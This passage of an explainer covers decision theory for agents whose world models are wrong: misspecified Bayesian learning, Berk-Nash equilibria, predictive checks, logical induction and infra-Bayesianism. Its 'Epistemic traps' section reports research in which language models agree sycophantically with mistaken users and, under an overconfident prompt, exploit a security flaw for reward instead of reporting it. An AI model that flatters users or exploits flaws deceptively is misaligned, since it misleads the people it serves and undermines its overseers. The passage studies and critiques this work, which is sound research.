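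With 100 possible inputs instead of 50, the recovery took much longer. When the noise really was the same everywhere, the method performed excellently, and the extra inputs did no harm. So when the truth is missing from the hypothesis class, adding hypotheses can make the agent's predictions worse.

The log loss was very good, so this does not contradict the loss bound. The agent predicts with a mixture of hypotheses, which can behave differently from every hypothesis in it. Complicated hypotheses with different weights agree where all inputs are zero and disagree elsewhere. Their mixture therefore gives confident predictions at zero and uncertain ones elsewhere, which is correct, although no single hypothesis in the class does this. Grünwald and van Ommen report in their 2017 published version that for samples of under 100 points, the mixture had a lower log loss than the closest hypothesis.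 Bad hypotheses gained probability because together they reproduced a pattern of noise that none of them could represent alone.

Their remedy is to slow learning by raising each likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η below 1. They choose η to minimize the average loss of single hypotheses drawn from the posterior, since the loss of the mixture would hide the problem. This worked well in nearly all of their experiments. It wouldn't help the agent with the fair coin, whose log-odds would still wander without limit, though in smaller steps of η log 3.

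Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen". With finitely many inputs, the agent eventually recovers. They infer from the trend that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs, but they have not proved this for regression. Grünwald and John Langford proved such a result for a more artificial classification problem.

### False models that confirm themselves

Unlike an agent that only observes, an agent that acts also influences which data it gets. The loss bound covers only the data the agent saw, so it doesn't limit how wrong the agent's predictions can be for actions it never took. This is one reason good predictions don't guarantee good choices. Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI's prediction bound holds without realizability, but the known optimality results for its actions all assume realizability.

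Esponda and Pouzo extend Berk's idea to agents that act. Let σ(*x*) be how often the agent takes action *x*, *Q*(·|*x*) the true distribution of the consequences, and *Q*_θ(·|*x*) their distribution under hypothesis θ. The distance of a hypothesis from the truth now depends on the agent's behaviour:

$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\; D\big(Q(\cdot|x)\,\big\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)$$

An action that the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so errors about it don't count. A strategy σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the agent can hold some belief that meets two conditions:

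- σ is the best strategy according to the belief.
- The belief gives probability only to hypotheses with the smallest possible *K*(σ, θ).

The agent's behaviour produces data that support its belief, and that belief makes the behaviour seem best. With several players, these conditions apply to each player. If the hypothesis classes contain the truth and the data single out one best-fitting prediction for every action, the conditions reduce to those of ordinary Nash equilibrium.

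In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, based on a story told by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, an instructor praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches a second one. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, so her comments have no effect. An unusually good performance tends to precede a worse one, and an unusually bad one tends to precede a better one. This is called regression to the mean, and the instructor's hypotheses leave it out. She assumes that the second performance equals the first, plus the effect of her comment, plus noise.

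Suppose she begins by praising every performance above the average and criticising every one below it. Praised performances average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so performance falls by 0.8 on average after praise and rises by 0.8 after criticism. She concludes that praise harms and criticism helps. She then starts criticising fairly good performances too, although unfair comments damage her reputation. Now she praises only excellent performances, so the decline after praise is even larger.

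If the penalty for an unfair comment is 1.8 times the performance's distance from the mean, she ends up criticising every performance that is less than one standard deviation above the mean. In her data, performance then falls by about 1.5 after praise and rises by about 0.3 after criticism. The difference of 1.8 exactly justifies her cutoff, so further experience will never change her mind. If her hypotheses had allowed for regression to the mean, she would have learned that her comments had no effect.

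A false model can also undermine itself. Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 and would sell 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The low price is better, since it earns 68 and the high price earns 20. The monopolist believes sales are *a* − *b* × price, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits sales at both prices, 42 − 4 × price, is outside these ranges.

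While the monopolist charges 2, the line 40 − 3 × price fits the data perfectly. That line predicts 10 sales at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist raises the price to 10. The monopolist then sells only 2 units, and every line that fits this result implies that the low price would earn more. Because each price produces data that favor the other, the only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one.

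Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but they don't prove that it always settles. Whether a false model leads to bad choices depends on whether it is wrong about the comparison behind the choice. In another example, a worker faces a progressive income tax but believes that the tax rate on each additional unit of income is constant. If her income varies around its average according to a bell curve, her estimate of that rate is correct on average at the effort she chooses, so she works exactly the right amount. A worker who instead confuses the rate on additional income with her average tax rate works too much.

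### Epistemic traps in AI systems

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. It argues that sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination and deception can be rational responses to a misspecified model of the world, and that better rewards alone may not remove them.

In their model of sycophancy, the agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects the mistake, and then receives approval or doesn't. The true probability of approval is *p*_S for agreeing and *p*_H for honesty. The agent's hypotheses have a single parameter θ: they give approval a probability of θ after agreement and 1 − θ after honesty. This assumes that the two probabilities add up to one. If the agent agrees in a share π of cases, the closest hypothesis is

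$$\theta^* = \pi\,p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

Suppose agreement wins approval 60% of the time and honesty 90% of the time. An agent that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6, infers that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest learns that θ is 0.1 and stays honest. Both are Berk-Nash equilibria, although honesty wins approval more often. If the true probabilities are 30% and 40%, each action makes the other look better, and the agent alternates between them, much like the monopolist. Honesty is the only behaviour that can persist exactly when *p*_H, the true probability that honesty wins approval, is above 1/2 and *p*_S, the true probability for agreement, is below 1/2. For an agent with a correct model, *p*_H would only need to exceed *p*_S.

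Xu and colleagues use the same equations for hallucination, with fluent falsehoods in place of agreement. In both cases the threshold of 1/2 comes from the assumption that the probabilities add up to one. An agent that kept a separate count for each action, and tried both often enough, would learn that honesty brings more reward. The theorem therefore applies to a real model only if a similar constraint links its beliefs.

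To test the predictions, the experimenters gave six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a series of questions from users with false beliefs, such as that the Earth is flat. The models chose "agree" or "correct" and scored 0 or 1. The experimenters varied each action's probability of earning a point over a 10 × 10 grid. Each run had 50 steps, and the prompt included the 10 most recent results. The models were reliably honest where the theory predicts honesty, switched actions often when both rarely earned a point, and varied widely between runs when both usually earned one.

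These results fit the theory, but they also fit a much simpler rule of repeating an action that has just earned a point and switching after one that hasn't. A model that followed this rule would mostly be honest when only honesty earned points, switch often when neither action did, and stay with either action for long stretches when both did. It would need no beliefs about approval. The experiment therefore can't show that the models' behaviour comes from a misspecified model of the world.

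The second experiment concerned deception. Reporting a security flaw always earned 10 points, while exploiting it earned 100, or lost 100 if the system caught the agent. Exploiting is the better choice if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. In the theory, the agent's hypotheses allow only a certain range for this chance. If the whole range is below 45%, the agent keeps exploiting however often it gets caught. If the whole range is above 45%, it never exploits. If the range includes values on both sides of 45%, an agent that always reports can remain honest because it never gathers data about the risk. However, the theory doesn't rule out exploitation in this case.

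Models given an "overconfident" prompt exploited the flaw almost every time, even when the system always caught them, while models given a "pessimistic" prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's prior beliefs determine whether it is safe, but in this experiment those beliefs came from the prompts. The overconfident prompt put the risk below 10% and included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The models followed such instructions, but their weights never changed, so the experiment doesn't show that training produces beliefs this rigid.

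Xu and colleagues recommend building agents that are unable to represent the optimistic beliefs that would justify deception. This would make the agent's model wrong on purpose, and the protection would depend on how much a successful exploit earns. An agent that can't put the risk below 90% is safe when a successful exploit earns 100 points. If the exploit earned 10,000, exploiting would be the better choice at any risk below about 99%, so the same agent could conclude that deception was worthwhile.

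## How can an agent notice that all its hypotheses are wrong?

Bayes' rule divides by P(*e*), the total probability the agent gave the evidence, so that the new probabilities add up to one. This division removes any sign that all the hypotheses fit badly. If every hypothesis had made the evidence a thousand times less probable, P(*e*) would also be a thousand times smaller, and the posterior would be the same. The posterior only ranks the hypotheses the agent already has, and by Berk's theorem it can approach certainty in a false one. To notice that all its hypotheses are wrong, the agent has to check how well its most probable hypothesis fits the data, not just whether it fits better than the others.

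### Predictive checks

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe a way to do this that goes back to the statisticians George Box and Donald Rubin. The agent uses its fitted model to simulate many data sets of the same size as the real one, and then looks at whether the real one would be unusual among them. It needs a test statistic *T*, which is a number calculated from the data that is large when the model fits badly. If *y* is the real data and *y*^rep a simulated set, the agent calculates

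$$\Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \,\big|\, y\big)$$

A very small value means that the model would hardly ever produce data like these.

Suppose the coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives 60 heads in 100 tosses. The agent that considers only 25% and 75% is then nearly certain of 75%. But a coin that lands heads 75% of the time would give about 25 tails, give or take 4, and this one gave 40. The probability of 40 or more tails from such a coin is about 0.0007. The agent can conclude that something is wrong with its best hypothesis, even though it has no better one.

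Some Bayesians object to rejecting a model without having a rival to replace it. They think an agent that takes other models seriously should add them to its hypothesis class and recompute the posterior. Gelman and Shalizi reply that however many models they write down, there are always others they haven't thought of and can't dismiss. They also point to physics around 1900, when the orbit of Mercury and several other anomalies made it clear that Newtonian physics needed changing, before anyone had developed relativity or quantum mechanics.

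A failed check can also suggest what to change. Gelman and Gary King studied how redrawing electoral districts affects the partisan bias of US state legislatures. They began with the usual model, in which redistricting shifts the bias by the same amount everywhere. A graph showed that past bias predicted later bias much better in states that had not redistricted. When they changed the model to allow for this, they found that redistricting mainly reduced bias, whichever party the bias had favoured.

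With enough data, almost any model of a complicated system will fail some check, so an agent learns little from the failure alone. It needs tests for errors that would affect the conclusions it cares about. Passing a test is also weak evidence for a model unless the test would probably have failed if the model had been wrong. Statisticians disagree about how often predictive checks meet this condition, since the model has usually been fitted to the same data used to check it.

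In Gelman and Shalizi's account, a human scientist checks the work of an idealised Bayesian agent that fully trusts its own hypothesis class. An embedded agent has to do both the inference and the checking with a single set of ideas.

### None of the above

Adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", with a small prior seems to be a simpler remedy, but Bayes' rule needs the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "none of the above" doesn't specify one.

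Suppose the agent with the coin gives the catch-all a prior of 2% and splits the rest evenly between 25% and 75%. What happens after 60 heads in 100 tosses depends on what the agent takes the catch-all to mean:

| If "none of the above" means | its posterior probability is |
|---|---|
| heads 40% of the time | 0.3% |
| heads 50% of the time | 55% |
| heads 60% of the time | 90% |

Each of these is an ordinary hypothesis that the agent could have listed from the start. Averaging over them gives the agent a larger hypothesis class, but the truth may still lie outside it, for example if the coin changes over time. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if someone could calculate a likelihood for the catch-all, including it would generally change the posterior substantially.

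### The probability of something new

In some situations an agent can estimate the probability of meeting something new without describing it. Suppose a robot has logged 1,000 faults of 60 different kinds. If it uses the observed frequencies as probabilities, they already add up to one and leave nothing for a 61st kind. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* traces a better method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who were trying to break the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

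$$\hat P(\text{next is new}) = \frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of observations}}$$

If 25 kinds of fault have each occurred exactly once in a log of 1,000 faults, the estimated chance that the next fault will be of a new kind is 25/1,000, or 2.5%. This works because if a fault picked at random from the log had come last, it would have been new only if its kind appears nowhere else, which is true of 25 of the 1,000.

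The method assumes that the faults are independent draws from a source that doesn't change. Even when this holds, its estimate can be imprecise. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its worst-case average squared error after *n* observations is between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n*. For 1,000 faults, that means a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points in the worst case, as large as the estimate itself. The error shrinks as the log grows, but the probability of a new fault may shrink faster. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the source, no estimator's error is guaranteed to become small relative to the probability it estimates.

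The estimate also gives only the total probability of all unseen outcomes. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that most results in this field give no probability for any particular unseen outcome. A robot that puts the chance of a new fault at 2.5% can't tell from that figure how likely the fault is to be a fire rather than a loose screw.

Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, treats such estimates as the beliefs of an agent that is unaware of what it might find. Being unaware of something means lacking the concept of it, which differs from having the concept and not knowing whether it applies. An unaware agent can still reason about events such as "the next fault is of a new kind" or "the next fault is of the same kind as the third". In one family of rules, after *T* observations of *K* different kinds,

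$$P(\text{new}) = \frac{\alpha K + \theta}{T + \theta}, \qquad P(\text{kind } j) = \frac{n_j - \alpha}{T+\theta}$$

where *n_j* is how often kind *j* has occurred. A larger θ means that the agent expected more novelty to begin with, and a larger α means that past novelty makes it expect more. For the robot's log, α = 0 and θ = 1 give a 0.1% chance of a new fault, while α = 0.5 and θ = 1 give 3.1%. The first is a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. It ignores how many kinds have turned up so far, so it would give the same answer if all 1,000 faults had been different.

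### Making room for a new possibility

Once the agent has discovered a new possibility, it has to take probability from the old ones. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that the ratios between the old probabilities should stay the same. If *P*₀ is the agent's belief before the discovery and *P*₁ its belief afterwards, then for any two old events *E* and *F*,

$$\frac{P_1(E)}{P_1(F)} = \frac{P_0(E)}{P_0(F)}$$

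If an agent gave its two explanations probabilities of 60% and 40%, and now adds a third at 20%, it would lower the first two to 48% and 32%. Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism. Adding a possibility scales the existing probabilities down in proportion, just as Bayes' rule scales the remaining ones up when evidence rules a possibility out.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that rationality does not generally require an agent to keep the old ratios between its hypotheses' probabilities when it thinks of a new possibility, because the new possibility can change how strongly the old evidence supports each hypothesis. For example, suppose a lander thinks the ground below is equally likely to be rock or sand. Its radar then picks up a strong echo, which rock produces 90% of the time and sand 10%, so rock is now nine times as probable as sand. Later the lander realises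 that half of all sand might have ice underneath, and that sand with ice under it produces strong echoes 90% of the time. Sand as a whole would then produce them 50% of the time, so the lander should consider rock only 1.8 times as probable as sand.

A defender could reply that ice is a third kind of ground, and that rock is still nine times as probable as sand without ice. This holds if the lander had never counted icy sand as sand. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes a model in which the agent keeps an event for everything it doesn't yet understand, and each discovery takes a piece out of that event. The ratio between rock and sand can stay the same if ice comes out of this event, but if ice comes out of "sand", the agent has to reassess how well sand explains the echo. The agent may not have decided in advance which case applies, because it had no concept of icy sand when it formed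 its beliefs.

The rule is more convincing for the robot's log. In Schipper's formulas, a new kind of fault leaves the counts of the old kinds unchanged, so their ratios stay the same. This makes sense if a new fault is no evidence about which of the old ones is more common. This reasoning doesn't justify keeping the ratios when a new idea changes the explanation of past data.

### Logical induction

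An agent can also be wrong because it hasn't worked out what its beliefs imply. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this logical uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines good reasoning for an agent that can't work out everything its beliefs imply.

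"Logical Induction" treats an agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a probability of 30% means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. A slow process keeps proving theorems as trading goes on. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares, and it exploits the agent if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means consistent with what has been proved so far. An agent is a logical inductor if no trader that a computer can run efficiently (in polynomial time) exploits it.

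Suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share a day. The trader's losses can't exceed what it spends before the proof arrives, and after that it gains 50 cents a day forever, so this agent is not a logical inductor. A trader can also profit without knowing what a sentence means. If a sentence and its negation both cost 30 cents, the trader can buy both for 60 cents, and together they are worth $1 whichever is true.

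Bayesians often defend probability theory with a similar argument about Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Avoiding every Dutch book would require knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant describe the new criterion as a weaker version of this requirement that counts only bets based on consequences someone can compute quickly.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it combines a growing list of traders, giving each a budget and putting less weight on those further down the list, and looks for prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". A trader that could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents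 or above would profit at any price. If it has to switch gradually, there is a price close to 50 cents at which it can gain almost nothing.

This helps with missing hypotheses because each trader only has to find one kind of mistake, rather than describe the whole world. It also prevents a problem that arises when an agent updates a computable prior on each new proof, where the agent's belief in a sentence can swing back and forth forever. If a logical inductor's price for a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. So every price converges, and the limiting prices are logically consistent. If the digits of π look random to every efficient trader, the agent learns to give a 10% probability to a distant digit being a 7.

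A logical inductor can learn patterns before anyone has proved them case by case. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs. On every day *n* after some day *N*, a logical inductor will be nearly certain that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*, even if running it would take many years.

But the criterion puts no limit on *N*, and the agent's beliefs can be very bad until then. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every sentence, a date by which the agent will be nearly certain of it if it is provable. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible. The criterion also allows any finite loss, so it doesn't rule out a single disastrous bet.

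Logical induction also doesn't tell an agent what to do. The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, and it can't prioritize the questions that matter for a decision. An agent that needs to know by tonight whether a bridge will hold can't make the algorithm work on that question first. The idea could extend to observations, since the traders could bet on the pixels of a camera image as well as on theorems, but the 2016 paper leaves that for later work.

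### When a model error matters

An agent that finds an error in its model still has to decide whether it can act on the model. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Dual-Frontier* that the size of the error isn't enough to decide this. Suppose two actions succeed 50% and 49.5% of the time, and the model puts the second at 50.5%. This error of one percentage point makes the agent choose the worse action, although its chance of success falls by only half a point. But a model can be wrong every time about the colour of a light and still lead to perfect decisions, if nothing depends on the colour.

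A small prediction error can also accompany a large loss. In one example, an agent has three actions but considers only the first two when planning. Its model predicts that both will fail, so it takes the first by default, which fails every time. The third action would always have succeeded. The model is exactly right about everything the agent observes, yet the agent loses the whole reward. More experience of the same kind can't show what to fix, because the agent never tries the second action. If that action would have succeeded, a better model would have been enough; otherwise, the fault lies in the planning.

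Small errors can build up too. Suppose a machine earns one point at each of 99 steps, but its model includes a 1% risk per step of a permanent breakdown that can't happen. The model predicts about 62 points, so an agent offered a safe 70 would take them and miss out on the other 29. Rules with sharp thresholds are also dangerous. If an agent abandons its mission whenever its model predicts any fuel leak, a negligible error about the fuel can make it give up the mission.

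If an agent picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and no plan's predicted value is off by more than β, then the chosen plan is worth at most 2β less than the best one. This guarantee requires predictions to be accurate to within β for every plan, including those the agent has never tried.

Zhu and colleagues therefore propose that an agent should depart from its usual behaviour only if

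$$S - B - \xi > 0$$

where *S* is the estimated advantage of the new plan, *B* is a bound on how far the model's errors could distort that advantage, and ξ allows for error in estimating *S*. With an advantage of 10, a bound of 6 and an estimation error of 2, the agent goes ahead. If the bound is 9, it keeps to its usual behaviour and tests the model further. Small advantages are expensive to confirm, because halving the advantage takes about four times as much evidence.

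In simulated worlds, this rule reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 requests. Zhu and colleagues also tried it with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on three sets of tasks that involve calling software tools. The language model's average success rate was 63% alone, 51% when it always followed a separate world model's suggestions, and 92% with the rule.

These results depend on a good value for *B*. In one version, the agent sets *B* from its past errors, which assumes that new decisions resemble the old ones. In another, it tests every action in every state, which is feasible only in small worlds. So the rule is useful when the agent knows roughly how wrong its model can be, but protects the agent much less in a kind of situation the agent has never met.

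*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more local approach, arguing that an agent's model needs to be accurate only for the steps its plans rely on, such as logging in to a website before buying something. The paper's test gives the agent a series of goals that all depend on one such step, and uses the agent's choices to estimate how likely it thinks the step is to succeed. But the test requires the true probability as an input. It could help an engineer who already knows that probability to certify an agent, but an agent couldn't use it on its own to find out where its model is wrong.

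### Choosing what to test

Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, but an agent believes that it is fair and that the tosses are independent. After 100 tosses there are 50 heads, as the agent expected. Its log loss is also the expected 1 bit per toss, as it would be for any sequence. But the coin has changed sides 99 times out of 99, and the agent's hypothesis predicts about 50 changes. Under that hypothesis, the probability of 99 changes is less than one in 10²⁹. This is overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis, but the agent will find it only if it thinks to count the changes.

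Running many tests helps only up to a point. If an agent runs 1,000 independent tests, each with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, it has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm even if its model is correct. It can require stronger evidence from each test, but then it will miss more real errors. A logical inductor that could bet on the tosses would in effect run every efficiently computable test, and some trader would profit from the alternation until the prices reflected it. However, the agent would have no guarantee that this would happen by any particular time.

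Other errors leave no trace in the data the agent has. For example, if a scale adds 20 grams to everything, the agent can't tell from the scale's readings alone. Gelman and Shalizi note that a model can still be criticized even if it passes every possible check, because it usually contains quantities that nobody observes. The agent also can't tell from its data if someone is feeding it false readings that match its expectations. Weighing the same object on a second scale could expose the 20-gram error, but the agent would have to think of that test too.

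## How should an agent choose when it knows its model is incomplete?

An agent can't test for every error in its model, so it often has to act on a model it knows is incomplete. It can assign a single probability to each thing it is unsure of and maximise expected utility as usual, or it can allow a range of probabilities and look for actions that turn out acceptably across the range.

### Sets of probabilities

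Suppose two urns each hold 100 balls, all black or red. Urn A has 50 of each, and urn B has unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn tend not to mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, take this example from Daniel Ellsberg and point out that no probability for urn B fits these preferences. If the probability of black in urn B is below 1/2, then the probability of red is above 1/2, and a bet on red in urn B should look better than any bet on urn A.

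An agent can express this difference with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. For urn A, the set has one member, which gives black a probability of 1/2. For urn B, it has a member for every probability of black from 0 to 1. If the agent learns that urn B has at most 25 red balls, the range for red shrinks to between 0 and 1/4. This kind of uncertainty is often called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Models that represent it with sets have a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*.

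A Bayesian agent can also record the difference between the urns by spreading probability over the possible contents of urn B. The spread affects how much later draws change the agent's beliefs. But for a single bet it averages out to 1/2, so the agent treats the two urns alike.

### The maximin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is to value each option by its lowest expected utility over the credal set *C*, and then to choose the option with the highest value:

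$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C}\; \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

Suppose a bet pays 10 if *A* happens and loses 8 otherwise. If *A* has probability *p*, the bet's expected value is 10*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 18*p* − 8. An agent that puts *p* at 0.5 values the bet at +1 and accepts it. If the agent can only say that *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected value is between −0.8 and +2.8. A maximin agent, which compares options by their worst-case expected value, declines because −0.8 is worse than the 0 it gets by not betting.

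The same agent also declines the opposite bet, which pays 10 if *A* doesn't happen and loses 8 if it does. Yet the two bets together always pay 2. If someone offers them one after the other, an agent that judges each bet alone turns down a guaranteed gain. It can avoid this by comparing complete plans, if it knows both bets are on offer.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms about preferences. Standard expected utility theory requires that an agent that prefers *f* to *g* also prefers a mixture of *f* and any third option *h* to the same mixture of *g* and *h*. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when *h* is equally good in every state of the world, because other options can serve as hedges. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For urn B, a bet on either colour might have no chance of winning,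 but tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives a 50% chance whatever the urn contains.

They prove that an agent whose preferences meet these axioms, along with some common ones, chooses as if it had a utility function and a credal set and followed the maximin rule. But the theorem doesn't determine which set the agent ought to have, and that can decide whether it takes a bet. Under maximin, the agent accepts the bet above if the lowest *p* in its set is above 4/9, or about 0.444. It therefore accepts with a range of 0.45 to 0.55 and declines with 0.4 to 0.6. An agent that couldn't justify a probability of exactly 0.5 may find it just as hard to justify a lower limit of exactly 0.4. The set can also exclude the true probability. If that probability is 0.3, the bet loses 2.6 on average, which is far worse than the worst case in either range.

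Making the set as wide as possible doesn't help, because the agent may then be unable to learn. Suppose its set includes every prior over a coin's bias. However many tosses the agent sees, the forecasts from some of those priors will have barely changed, so its range of probabilities for heads on the next toss will still run from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and choice built on sets of this kind. Diffractor (the pen name of Alexander Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy proposed it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) for agents that can't assume realizability. Kosoy originated most of the ideas.

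A hypothesis in this theory can describe some features of the world and leave out the rest. Their example is "every other bit is a 0", for an agent that observes a sequence of bits. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions over sequences with this property. The remaining bits can follow any pattern, including one that no computer could generate. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis would also have to assign probabilities to those bits, and could easily get them wrong.

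Suppose the agent earns a point for each bit it guesses correctly. Under this hypothesis, it is sure to earn a point on every second bit. It assumes the worst case for the others, that it always guesses wrong, so it is guaranteed an average of half a point per bit. Diffractor and Vanessa use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst case. Murphy knows the agent's policy, its complete plan for what to do after every possible history, and chooses the world in which that policy does worst. If the real world isn't hostile, the agent will do better than its guarantee.

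An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many hypotheses, and it can give them ordinary prior probabilities and learn which ones hold. This partly answers the objection that maximin makes an agent too cautious, like a driver who never leaves home because anything could happen. An infra-Bayesian driver can learn that its brakes nearly always work, and assume the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open, such as what a particular pedestrian will do.

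*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines precisely when a hypothesis is true. Its hypotheses, called models, assign each action a set of possible outcome distributions. A model is true if the real distribution of outcomes always falls within the set for the action taken, whatever has happened before. The real distribution can change from round to round, and can even respond to the agent's past behaviour. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot, which might model the movement of objects well with a fixed distribution but needs a set for the behaviour of people.

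Several models can be true at once. Suppose a delivery robot has two models. Under the first, the robot gets through the corridor at least 70% of the time, and anything may happen in the lift. Under the second, the lift works at least 90% of the time, and anything may happen in the corridor. If both are true, the robot should learn to succeed about 90% of the time or more. If only the first is true, it should still reach about 70%. It never needs to model the people in the corridor or the machinery of the lift.

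Weaker models are more likely to be true, but they guarantee less. The weakest, "anything can happen", is true of every world, so an agent can always include at least one true model, but that model guarantees nothing. If the corridor works only half the time and the lift fails too, both of the robot's useful models are false, and the robot is left without a useful guarantee.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

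An agent that uses the maximin rule can make a good plan and then abandon it after an observation it had expected. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It may be in either of two worlds, and it has no probabilities for them:

- In COPY, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up, and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

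Before the toss, the best plan without randomising is to say "tails" whichever side comes up. This earns an average of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees an average of at least 0.5. Naming the side that came up would earn 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what it can still earn, each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0. The agent then has no reason to keep to its plan. The infra-Bayesian update also keeps a record, for each world, of what the plan would have contributed if the coin had landed tails. That comes to 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and including it breaks the tie:

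| After heads, the agent says | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads", ignoring the tails branch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "tails", ignoring the tails branch | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "heads", counting the tails branch | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails", counting the tails branch | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Each world in the agent's set therefore needs an extra number. Its value is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\text{reward}] + b$$

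where μ is the probability distribution over what can still happen, λ is the probability that the world gave to the observations so far, and *b* is the contribution of the branches that didn't happen. After heads, λ is 1/2 in both worlds, and *b* is 0.5 in one and 0.25 in the other.

Under the maximin rule, the agent's answer after heads depends on what it would have earned after tails, because *b* differs between worlds and so affects which world is the worst case. A Bayesian with a single distribution can ignore the tails branch, because it would add the same amount to every option.

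Diffractor and Vanessa consider only policies that don't randomise, because a randomising agent needs random bits that the rest of the world can neither read nor influence, and an embedded agent can't assume it has them. They treat a random number generator as part of the environment and allow that it may be biased or insecure.

### What the regret bounds cover

An agent's regret is the difference between what it could have earned by some standard and what it did earn. A common standard is the best single policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a result that makes this standard impractical here: in some problems of this kind, the regret grows exponentially with the number of steps in a task. They use the agent's guarantee as the standard instead. If *f*^M(*a*) is the worst-case expected reward of action *a* under model *M*, the regret over *T* rounds is

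$$\max_{\theta \text{ satisfying } M}\Big(T\cdot \max_a f^M(a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\Big)$$

where θ is an environment and *r*_t is the reward in round *t*. An agent with low regret for every model will earn about as much as the best guarantee that any true model offers, or more.

To learn which models to trust, their agent runs a kind of prediction market, partly inspired by logical induction. Each model has a bettor, who reliably profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts differ from the model's. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep profiting. This limits the forecasts' errors. A single round's squared error can be as large as 1, but for a true model among 1,000, the squared errors add up to at most about 12 over any number of rounds, with 99% probability.

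Another bettor, a pessimistic one, profits when the forecasts are too optimistic. Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7, the real reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecasts are consistent with the model, so the model's own bettor makes nothing from the error, but the pessimistic bettor profits.

Appel and Kosoy apply this to tasks that come in episodes of *H* steps, with *S* possible states and *A* possible actions. After *T* episodes, the regret is at most of the order of

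$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, so a hundred times as many episodes make it ten times smaller. In the best earlier bound, it would become less than five times smaller.

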